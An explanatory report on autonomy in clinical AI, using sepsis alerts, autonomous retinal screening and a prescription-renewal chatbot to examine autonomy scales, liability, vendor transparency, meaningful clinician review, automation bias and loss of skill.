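# Autonomy in clinical AI and what it requires of transparency and vendor accountability

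## Clinical AI and the human decision it supports or replaces

A clinical AI system is software that uses machine learning (methods that derive rules from past data) or a language model (the technology behind chatbots) to produce output that bears on a patient's diagnosis, treatment or triage. Many of these systems are assistive, meaning that their output takes effect only after a clinician decides to act on it. An autonomous system's output takes effect, within a set scope, without a clinician first reviewing the case. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with chest X-rays. An assistive tool shows a radiologist the probability that an X-ray is abnormal, while an autonomous one picks out the normal X-rays and writes their reports without a radiologist ever seeing them. The European Union has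 approved an autonomous product of this kind, ChestLink.

Autonomy in this sense is a property of software. It is separate from the patient's autonomy, meaning the right to decide about one's care, and one does not determine the other. A chatbot that renews a prescription with no doctor involved may still ask for the patient's consent and offer a human doctor at every step, while a purely advisory hospital alert can run on every admitted patient without asking for their consent.

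### Three cases

The advisory alert concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that gives each adult in the emergency department or on a ward a risk score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. A high score sets off an alert, which a doctor may ignore. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) cites Epic's own count of 731 hospitals using the second version of the model in August 2025.

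The second case is IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, a system that checks for diabetic retinopathy. This is damage that diabetes causes to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and it is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease, with no eye specialist present. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine to be authorised by the agency. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of one of its competitors, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

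The third is Doctronic, a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for Utah residents under a special agreement with the state. It is meant to become autonomous in stages. In July 2026, human doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to drop that step soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Associated Press).

### From vendor to patient

Epic's sepsis score starts with the vendor, the company that develops or sells the system and controls its design and updates. Epic's engineers train the model and set conditions for its use. For instance, they advise hospitals to discard any score from the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count has not come back. They can also correct or withdraw the model, so they are the first people who can stop a bad output, though only for all patients at once.

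The deployer, the organisation that uses the system on patients, makes the next decisions. Here the deployer is a hospital. Its staff decide whether to switch the model on, whether to tune it on data from the hospital's past patients, and which score should trigger an alert. If they set that threshold high, a middling score triggers no alert. A score above the threshold alerts a nurse or doctor, who is the first person able to weigh it against the patient's condition. The clinician may dismiss the alert, order blood cultures, or start antibiotics. The patient, if well enough, can still refuse the treatment.

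The retinal camera has the same early stopping points, but then a gap in human review. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe a routine in which a member of the clinic's existing staff, with about four hours of training, takes four photographs. One algorithm checks their quality within seconds and prompts the operator to retake poor ones, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. A second algorithm looks for small haemorrhages and other typical lesions and returns a single result. The operator can stop a case if the pictures are bad, but is not trained to dispute the reading. The result then goes directly into the patient's health record, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*. An eye care provider sees patients with a positive result and can overturn it, but patients with a negative result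 go home without that review.

For the chatbot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lays out the path in some detail:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares this with a national prescription database.
3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and overdue laboratory tests, then applies clinical guidelines.
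4. If the records conflict or an answer raises a safety concern, the software escalates the case, which means handing it to a physician, here one who works for Doctronic.
5. Otherwise the renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point, the pharmacist can send a doubtful renewal back to a physician, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But Doctronic is both vendor and deployer. In the sepsis case, the hospital has its own reasons to distrust Epic's settings and can change them, whereas no separate organisation has that role between Doctronic's engineers and its patients.

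Both autonomous designs send only some of their results to a human. Eye specialists see the camera's positive results but not its negative ones. Doctronic's physicians will see the doubtful renewals, but only later samples of the approved ones. The dangerous errors are therefore a diseased eye that the camera clears and a renewal that should not have been approved, though a pharmacist might question the renewal.

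### How accurate is accurate?

People often confuse four measures that recur in this field. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which is what a clinician with a positive result wants to know. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who don't have it.

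The counts from the retinal trial, whose authors include staff of the vendor, make a convenient example. Abràmoff and colleagues compared the camera with expert graders at a specialist reading centre in 819 patients:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera flags the patient | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Camera clears the patient | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

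Sensitivity is 87% (173 of 198) and specificity is 90% (556 of 621). Positive predictive value is 73% (173 of 238) and negative predictive value is 96% (556 of 581). A clinic would have sent home the 25 patients in the lower left cell, who had disease that needed attention.

Predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Nearly a quarter of these patients had it, partly because the trial recruited some of them in a way that raised that share. If a clinic used the same camera, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 1,000 patients of whom only 50 had the disease, it would detect about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 100 of the other 950. Positive predictive value would fall to roughly 30%.

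Wong and colleagues studied a sepsis alert model across 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, where between 2% and 7% of visits involved sepsis. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases. Specificity was respectable, at 83% to 96%, but positive predictive value was only 13% to 26%, so between 74% and 87% of flagged patients, depending on the site, did not develop sepsis. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a score of 30 would flag a patient at the first site but not at the second.

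The figure a vendor can honestly quote also depends on whether it counts hospital stays or individual predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a positive predictive value of 14.5% for the same model when each hospital stay counts once. When each prediction counts separately, the value drops to about 4%, or some 24 false alerts for every true one.

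A hospital can tolerate such figures because a clinician decides whether to give antibiotics after an alert. If the alert started treatment automatically, most of the people treated would not have sepsis. An error rate that is tolerable in an assistive system may be unacceptable in an autonomous one, so nobody can judge from accuracy figures alone whether an error rate is acceptable.

### Who oversees the system and who answers for harm

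Three public bodies are outside the chain from vendor to patient. A device regulator decides whether a company may market a medical product, and for what use. In the United States this is the FDA, which authorised the retinal camera for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A professional licensing board decides who may practise medicine and can discipline those who practise badly. A court decides whether someone must compensate an injured patient.

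In the United States, the federal government regulates medical products and the states regulate medical professionals. A chatbot that prescribes does not fit neatly into either category. Perrone reports that Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, while some experts think it has crossed into the FDA's jurisdiction. An FDA spokesperson said that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot.

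The two legal claims that matter most in court are malpractice and product liability. Malpractice is harm caused by a health care provider whose conduct falls below the accepted standard of care, which is what a reasonable doctor would have done given medical custom and the knowledge of the time. Product liability is a producer's responsibility for harm caused by a defective product, often without proof that anyone was careless. If a doctor dismisses a correct sepsis alert without looking at the patient, who then dies, the family's natural claim is malpractice. If a faulty update makes the retinal software report no disease in photographs that show bleeding, the patient's lawyer will turn to product liability, because no clinician read the photographs and there may be no clinician's conduct to complain of.

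Saenz and colleagues point out that a patient might also sue a developer for ordinary negligence, for example if the developer tested the system on the same data it had used for training. A hospital might sue for breach of contract if the software performs worse than the vendor promised. Contracts can also shift liability in advance. The maker of the retinal camera accepts liability in place of the clinician, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

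Transparency and accountability are different requirements, though lawyers and regulators often mention them together as if one brought the other. Transparency concerns what a company discloses, to whom and when, while accountability concerns who must answer for a harm and remedy it. The Utah agreement covers them in separate clauses. For transparency, Doctronic must tell users that they are dealing with AI and where they can complain, log every decision point, and send the state monthly reports. On accountability, the agreement preserves injured patients' existing legal remedies, but the state's licensing division gives up some of its own powers. It will not pursue the software for practising without a licence, nor discipline a physician whose only part in a renewal was to be the named prescriber. A patient could therefore receive every required disclosure and still have no clear answer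 about whom to sue.

Epic's sepsis model is an example of thin disclosure. Epic released the second version in 2022, and Wong and colleagues, writing in 2026, knew of no earlier external validation across several centres. They cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as the source for the company's own accuracy figures. Those figures held up quite well, but a hospital that wanted to check them before switching the model on would have had to do the work itself, and a patient's lawyer trying to prove a defect would have had even less information to start with.

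### What the clinician was there to do

A clinician who reviews a case may notice changes in the patient's health as well as check the software's answer. Alan Smith, a family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that after six months he often finds a patient's history or situation has changed. He pointed to the blood thinners on Doctronic's list of about 190 medicines, which become dangerous if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued similarly in a joint letter to the board's chair that doctors sometimes discover a patient is getting worse when they handle a refill request. Doctronic's questions can reveal some of these changes, but only if patients know the answers and give them.

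The retinal trial is a small example of this. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the camera flagged five of them. The camera was screening for diabetic disease, so the other six results were not errors in the ordinary sense, but an eye specialist examining those six patients might have noticed the enlarged cup.

The human judgement these systems replace is often weaker than this suggests, and sometimes absent. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of the disease that expert graders found. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, so for many the alternative to AI screening is no examination. Doctronic, which has an interest in the claim, argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without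 any contact with the patient.

A clinician's judgement is thus one safeguard among several, along with testing before sale, limits on scope, escalation, the pharmacist and the threat of a lawsuit. If a system's design removes that judgement, something must replace it. Higher accuracy could make up for the errors a doctor would have caught, but it would not provide anyone to ask about the ulcer, or anyone for an injured patient to hold responsible.

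## Degrees of autonomy and how they are defined

A system's degree of autonomy is the extent to which its output affects a patient without a human deciding on that case. Epic's sepsis alert has very little autonomy and Doctronic's planned design has a lot. Many systems fall in between, and several groups have tried to define numbered levels for them. Most borrowed from the car industry's standard, which runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a human driver. Medicine has no agreed equivalent, so the same device can be at level 2 on one scale and level 4 on another.

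### The main scales

In 2020 Danielle Bitterman and colleagues proposed five levels of autonomy for medical AI, which they describe in *Defining autonomy in medical AI* as a risk-based model. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, list the levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. A system's level depends on who monitors the patient and responds, whether a clinician is available as backup, and how limited the software's medical field and patient population are. At levels 1 and 2 the clinician decides. At level 3 the software decides, but a clinician can take over. At level 4 the software works without a backup clinician in a limited field and population, and at level 5 that limit is removed too. Bitterman's group doubted that anyone would reach level 5 safely in the near term, because each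 new field and population would need its own clinical testing.

*Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) defines levels from 0 to 4 and illustrates them with drug dosing. Level 0 is ordinary care without AI. At level 1, doctors can see a recommended dose and are free to ignore it. At level 2, the software changes the dose itself while a doctor continually checks. The continual checking stops at level 3, so the software has to detect when its output is uncertain and request help. Level 4 has no human backup, which the group thought unrealistic for drug dosing in 2021 and perhaps never desirable. The scale assigns the final decision and the "burden of responsibility" to the human up to level 2 and to the AI from level 3.

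Verdicchio and Perin object to splitting responsibility between clinician and AI in this way, though they are responding to Bitterman's version. They argue that software cannot bear responsibility at all, and that the split leaves out most of the people involved. In their example of software that looks for malformations in brain scans, a missed malformation could be the fault of the scanner's maker, the supplier of the image-processing software, the keepers of the reference atlas, the researchers who chose which measurements to use, the programmers, or the clinician. Their argument seems right about responsibility, but it is a weaker objection to using levels only to describe who reviews what.

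The American Medical Association (AMA) needed categories for a more practical reason, because it maintains the codes with which American doctors bill insurers. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* took effect in 2022, and the panel in charge of the codes revised it in May 2026. It has three categories:

- Assistive software points out relevant data without deriving a new measure or a conclusion. Marking suspicious spots on a mammogram is an example.
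- Augmentative software derives a new measure, such as an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and leaves the interpretation to a doctor.
- Autonomous software reaches a clinical interpretation by itself. At level I it makes a recommendation that a doctor must accept or reject. At level II it must give the doctor a reasonable opportunity to cancel an action before it happens. At level III it starts the action automatically and continues unless a doctor intervenes, although a doctor must still review its performance, typically over many actions.

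The AMA would classify a treatment recommendation that takes effect only after a doctor signs it as "autonomous", but Festor and colleagues would classify it as only level 1. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* that the AMA's categories describe the software's work in relation to the doctor's so that insurers can value each properly. Interpreting a scan is a large share of the work even if a doctor makes the final decision.

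The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, bases its guidance for manufacturers, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), on functions instead of levels of autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) lists the four functions as generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. The IEC guidance gives three example methods for turning these functions into a degree of autonomy and applies the idea to devices including a powered leg brace and an automated external defibrillator, which detects whether a collapsed person needs a shock.

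The table below compares the four schemes by what happens to the software's output. The match is approximate. The IEC does not prescribe a single scale of levels, so the IEC column is an application of the four functions.

| What happens | Bitterman and colleagues | Festor and colleagues | AMA, 2026 wording | IEC functions that the software performs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not numbered | 0 | Not covered | None |
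| Software presents or measures data | 1 | 1 | Assistive or augmentative | Part of monitoring |
| Software recommends, clinician decides | 2 | 1 | Autonomous I | Generate |
| Software acts after a delay unless a clinician cancels | No clear place | No clear place | Autonomous II | Generate, select, execute |
| Software acts while a clinician watches continuously | Between 2 and 3 | 2 | Autonomous III | Generate, select, execute |
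| Software acts alone and can call a clinician | 3 | 3 | Autonomous III | All four |
| Software acts in a limited setting with no backup | 4 | 4 | None, since level III requires a doctor's oversight | All four |
| Software acts in any setting with no backup | 5 | None, since level 4 assumes a defined scope | None | All four |

### What a single number hides

If each of the IEC's four functions belongs to either a person or a machine, there are 16 ways to divide the work. A score that only counted the machine's functions would reduce them to five values, from 0 to 4, and six quite different arrangements would score 2. In one, software works out the possible doses and picks one, then a nurse gives the drug and watches the patient. In another, a doctor picks the dose, and a pump delivers it and sounds an alarm if the patient's readings change. The nurse in the first arrangement may notice a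 dangerous dose before giving it, but the pump in the second will probably deliver it.

It therefore helps to ask separately who chooses and who acts. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) goes further and recommends setting the degree of automation separately for gathering data, analysing it, making the decision and carrying it out. A hospital could fully automate the first two for a given task and leave the decision to a doctor.

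The levels also do not specify when review happens. A doctor can protect a patient by checking a prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Sampling last month's prescriptions can reveal a pattern of errors and protect later patients, but may be too late for the people in the sample. On Festor's and Bitterman's scales, level 3 means that a clinician is available for the cases the software hands over, but does not specify whether anyone ever reviews the rest.

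The meaning of a system's autonomy also depends on its scope. Doctronic's autonomy would mean something different if its list of about 190 medicines had three on it, or three thousand. Nagy and Haidegger score surgical robots on three separate axes: independence from humans, complexity of the surroundings and complexity of the task. A robot that moves pegs around a training board unaided would score high on independence but very low on task complexity. Bitterman's scale includes scope mainly at the top, where it separates level 4 from level 5.

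Systems with similar autonomy can differ in whether their actions can be undone. Shujaat (2026), in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, compares software that plans a series of tooth-straightening aligners with a similarly autonomous system that prepares bone for surgery. A dentist can correct a poor aligner plan later, but can't put back bone that has been removed. Shujaat's framework assigns levels from 0 to 5 to each function of a device instead of to the whole device. It also asks developers to state the limits within which they have validated the function, including the setting, the type of patient, the procedure and how long the action remains reversible. Shujaat acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework empirically. It also takes more work to use than a single number, which may be why single numbers remain popular.

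Even a full description of these features omits some of what an investigator would want to know after an accident. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* making explicit who started the task, who approved the handover to a human, who carried out the rescue and who remained accountable for the final decision, roles that four different people could fill on one hospital shift.

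### Four hard cases

Some insulin pumps read a glucose sensor and adjust the flow of insulin without human input. Saenz and colleagues classify insulin pumps as autonomous systems without AI, because traditional ones follow relatively simple predefined rules. *The Advances in Computer Vision That Are Enabling More Autonomous Actions* instead distinguishes automatic devices, which act without interpreting data, from autonomous ones, which interpret sensor readings before they act. It gives the example of two surgical staplers, an automatic one that fires whenever the surgeon activates it and an autonomous one that measures the tissue and does not fire if it is too thick or too thin. A pump that adjusts insulin based on glucose readings is autonomous by this definition, whether or not it uses machine learning. The AMA's taxonomy does not depend on the type of technology either. By mid-2026,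 the AMA's panel had accepted 43 codes classified under this taxonomy, some of them for insulin dosing, as the AMA reported in *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

Automatic drug dosing is harder to assign to a level. Festor and colleagues put it at level 2 when it is used during surgery, because an anaesthetist sets the target and watches throughout. *BehaviorSFT* (2025), which has its own scale from 0 to 5, gives dose adjustment within set limits as an example of level 4. Both placements make sense, because the first assumes constant supervision and the second assumes long periods without any. Festor and colleagues also say that a level is meaningful only for a particular task and environment. On that principle, a pump that doses a sleeping patient at home is at level 3 if it can raise an alarm. The person who hears the alarm will usually be the patient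 or a parent, who has no obvious place on Bitterman's scale because it assumes the backup is a clinician. AMA level III fits surprisingly well, since a doctor who looks through several weeks of glucose readings is reviewing the pump's performance over many doses.

Software that only reorders a radiologist's worklist can be rated low or high in autonomy, depending on which task is being rated. Festor and colleagues assign level 1 to software that detects possible strokes on brain scans and alerts a doctor, who still makes the diagnosis. That level is fair if the task is diagnosis. If the task is deciding which scan to read first, the software generates an order, selects it and puts it into effect, perhaps without a human looking at the choice. Moving one scan up the list moves others down. In a queue of 40 scans at five minutes each, a scan that drops from third place to last waits over three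 hours instead of ten minutes, which could matter a great deal to a patient with a bleed that the software missed. The AMA's categories are also hard to apply, because an alert that only points to a scan looks assistive, but an urgency score is a derived measure and would make the software augmentative. Shujaat's approach handles this case best because it gives each function its own level, with low autonomy for diagnosis and high autonomy for sequencing.

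ChestLink is software that reports only normal chest X-rays. Under *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2021), it looks like level 3, or conditional automation, in which software decides alone under preset conditions and a radiologist must be available when those conditions are not met. It also seems to fit the category of partially automated decisions in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, an article on European data protection law. In this category, the software makes the medical decision but asks for human input in certain cases. Both labels describe the system as a whole, but its autonomy differs between patients. If the software classifies an X-ray as normal, no radiologist reads it, and for that patient the system is about as autonomous as it could be. Otherwise, a radiologist reads it as before.

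Specialist backup is of limited use here because, as with the retinal camera, the dangerous errors are among the results that no specialist sees. Bitterman's level 3 would be correct for the service as a whole, but the patients at most risk are in something closer to level 4. The AMA's three autonomous levels have a related problem, because they depend on whether a doctor implements, cancels or interrupts an action, and a normal report usually leads to no action.

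Suppose software proposes a change to a hospital patient's blood pressure medicine at noon, alerts the doctor, and sends the order at half past twelve unless the doctor cancels. If the doctor is in surgery until two, the order goes out. This is level 6 on an older ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare* describes a level 6 system as one that gives the user a set time to veto an action, and a level 5 system as one that acts if the user approves. If nobody responds, the level 6 system acts and the level 5 system does not.

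Festor's scale has no good place for the order. The doctor is not checking continually, as level 2 requires, and the software has not requested help with an uncertain case, as it would at level 3. The AMA would call the order level II, and the 2026 revision makes that clearer. In the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures* (2025), level II software started an action with an opportunity for override, but the action "may require" a doctor to implement it. An order that waited for approval and an order that went ahead without it could both have qualified. The new text drops "may require" and puts the opportunity to cancel before the action. How long counts as "reasonable" remains open, and the level does not establish whether half an hour gives a busy doctor a real chance to review the order.

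### Capability and marketing

A system can be very capable and have no autonomy. In most surgical robots that the FDA has cleared, the surgeon still generates, selects, executes and monitors every movement, according to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*. The robot filters out hand tremor and may block movement into forbidden areas, but it doesn't propose a strategy for the patient. A public defibrillator is far more autonomous, though it is a much simpler device. Autonomy can also change while capability stays the same. Doctronic's software will become more autonomous when doctors stop reviewing each prescription renewal, even if the software itself hasn't improved.

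*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition* (2026) separates capability from autonomy, listing types of capability in one group and levels of autonomy, from 0 to 5, in another. However, it labels autonomy level 4 "AI as an expert", which describes capability. The two are still connected, because a hospital should want evidence of capability before it grants autonomy. Festor and colleagues' level 3, for example, is safe only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong.

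The word "autonomous" is unreliable in product descriptions. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls its top level "fully autonomous" but allows for human escalation when something unusual happens, which would make it level 3 in Festor and colleagues' scheme. The maker of the retinal camera uses a definition on its website from Abramoff, Tobey and Char's *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, under which an autonomous system makes clinical decisions without human oversight and its creator assumes medical liability. Taken literally, this would let a vendor make its system non-autonomous by refusing liability, without changing how the system treats patients. The definition works better as a proposal about who should bear liability.

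*Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026), from PHTI, an American institute that evaluates health technology, uses four levels of autonomy and places most commercial products at level 1 (assistive) or level 2 (semi-autonomous). PHTI wants more autonomy, arguing that the full value of AI depends on reaching the upper two levels.

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) is an interview study of the gap between the advertised and actual autonomy of "agentic" AI, a term vendors use for systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement. Startups selling such systems, across all industries, raised $3.8 billion in 2024. Between August and December 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 people in the United States, including developers, people who install AI in hospitals, and clinicians who use it.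 They selected some participants to cover these groups and found others through referrals. Each video interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and followed a flexible list of questions. The team then used grounded theory, building categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

Participants did not agree on what "agentic" means. Developers tended to mention planning, memory and the use of software tools, while people closer to patients described automating a workflow with set steps. Nearly all participants said current systems need continuing human oversight, and one described them as "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that send electrical pulses into the brain. The assistant cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, but the clinician still reviews the settings before they take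 effect. Participants saw the most success in documentation, billing and requests for insurers' approval, where a mistake is less likely to injure someone directly.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. The retinal camera shows that this claim is too strong, though it is more plausible for the agentic systems discussed in the interviews. They also write that such systems operate with "decreasing autonomy", but a single round of interviews cannot show a trend. The sample is small, and the only two participants listed as clinical end users are a medical student and a nurse practitioner. The study does establish fairly well that informed people in the field use the same word for very different systems.

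The researchers think this confusion makes it easier to avoid blame. A developer can call the product a mere tool, a hospital can point to the vendor's promises of autonomy, and the clinician remains liable either way. At a minimum, they want explicit disclosure of what a system can do, as opposed to how it is marketed. For something like the blood pressure order, the autonomy level alone would not be enough, because a hospital would also need to know what the software does when nobody answers the alert.

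## When a clinician's review counts as human intervention

The autonomy scales mostly rank a system lower if a clinician reviews its output, but they include little detail on how good the review has to be. A hospital's records can look the same for a radiologist who studies a scan for five minutes before accepting the software's reading and one who clicks "approve" on forty readings in a row.

### The conditions of meaningful review

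Review is meaningful when a clinician assesses a specific output for a specific patient before it takes effect, and has the time, information, skill and authority to change it. Nominal review is formally in place but is unlikely to catch an error.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws similar conditions from general research on automation. It divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, people must be shown the right cues, notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, they need permission, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation, and a practical action must be available at that moment.

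Any one of these can be missing when the others are present. A doctor who has ten minutes to check a blood thinner renewal but sees only the software's summary won't learn of an ulcer that the patient didn't mention. A junior radiologist may see that a report is wrong but need a senior colleague's permission to change it. Formal authority can also be weak in practice. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward staff for accepting AI outputs quickly.

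The software's explanations are less informative than they seem. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that highlighted regions and written rationales are often approximations that the software computes after making its prediction. They can increase a clinician's trust without helping the clinician tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

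Four weaker arrangements also involve a clinician:

| Arrangement | What the clinician does | Protection for the patient concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Checks some outputs, such as one in twenty | Only for patients in the sample, and only if the check comes before the output takes effect |
| Later audit | Looks for patterns in past outputs | Usually none, though later patients may benefit |
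| Standing veto | May cancel an action but does not have to look at it | Only if the clinician happens to look in time |
| Signature | Approves every output, perhaps unread | Depends on what the clinician did before signing |

Sampling and audit are still valuable because they can reveal problems that no one could see in a single case. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of individual outputs. For example, Sánchez describes an independent test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed the model before anyone outside the company published such a test. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so even a careful doctor had little chance of noticing how often the model failed.

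Real-time and systemic oversight therefore can't replace each other. Clinicians regularly audit a sample of ChestLink's normal reports, according to *Clinician in the AI Loop*, an article by Hardian Health, a consultancy whose clients include ChestLink's maker. These audits may well keep the error rate low, but they are not meaningful review of each X-ray.

### How much time a review takes

A clinician who has to approve 300 outputs in an hour has 12 seconds for each, with no breaks. In that time the clinician would have to open the case, look at the evidence, compare it with the output and decide.

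Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British NHS Breast Screening Programme as they read mammograms with AI support. Even these experienced readers, doing a familiar task, took a median of 25 seconds when the software marked nothing and 34 seconds when it marked four or more areas, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. At 25 seconds each, 300 cases would take just over two hours. Less visual tasks take much longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues found that doctors working with AI on written diagnostic cases spent more than ten minutes on each, or fewer than six cases an hour.

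A hospital could use the software to pick out the 30 most doubtful outputs, which would give the clinician two minutes for each. That is probably a better use of the hour, but the other 270 outputs would then get no meaningful review, including any wrong ones to which the software gave a high confidence score.

Nominal review is also hard to detect from the results. If the software is right 99% of the time, about three of the 300 outputs are wrong, and a clinician who approves everything unread will be right about the other 297. Sánchez suggests studying how often clinicians override the software, but warns that the figure is ambiguous. A rate near zero could mean that nobody is checking, or that the model is accurate and the cases are easy, while a high rate could mean vigilance or tired staff dismissing alerts.

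### Automation bias

Even with enough time, reviewers tend to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. This is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in medicine in a well-known 2023 study. As Sánchez recounts it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. No real product makes errors that often, so the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to automation bias, but not how often it occurs in a clinic.

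Many hospitals would respond by training their staff. In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

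The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The share of cases with a correct first-choice diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if it had no effect on the other half, the loss on the affected cases was around 28 points. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The doctors had over 12 minutes per case, so being rushed through each one in 12 seconds can't explain the lower scores.

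Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't establish whether the course helped at all. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of the 14-point difference came from doctors following bad advice and how much came from their missing the help that good advice gave the other group. Both probably contributed, but only following bad advice is automation bias in the strict sense.

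The study by Taib and colleagues separates these better, because it compares each reader with and without AI. The ten readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then again six weeks later with a commercial product. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers the software had missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers, so the readers seem to have searched less thoroughly when the software found nothing.

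False alarms had a different effect. On 14 cases where the software had wrongly marked something as suspicious, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it, so readers cleared more healthy women. They apparently dismissed many of the marks. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, but the difference is important because readers can examine a false mark, while nothing alerts them to a cancer the software has missed.

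Other readers do follow false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in arteries) on 20 brain scans. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63%. This is weak evidence because there were only three readers at each level, but it fits the pattern in Dratsch's experiment, where skill reduced the bias.

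Automation bias may partly reflect a tendency to trust advice from any source, human or machine. Sánchez cites an earlier experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the software with a senior colleague might therefore leave part of the problem in place, although software can advise on far more cases an hour than a colleague can.

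### Loss of skill

To catch the software's mistakes, a reviewer needs to be able to do the task without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggest that routine use of AI may erode this ability. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting polyps during colonoscopy. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies performed without the software in the three months before its introduction with 648 performed without it in the three months after. The share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the decline persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the researchers did not randomise the patients or the timing, so another change during those months could explain the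 decline.

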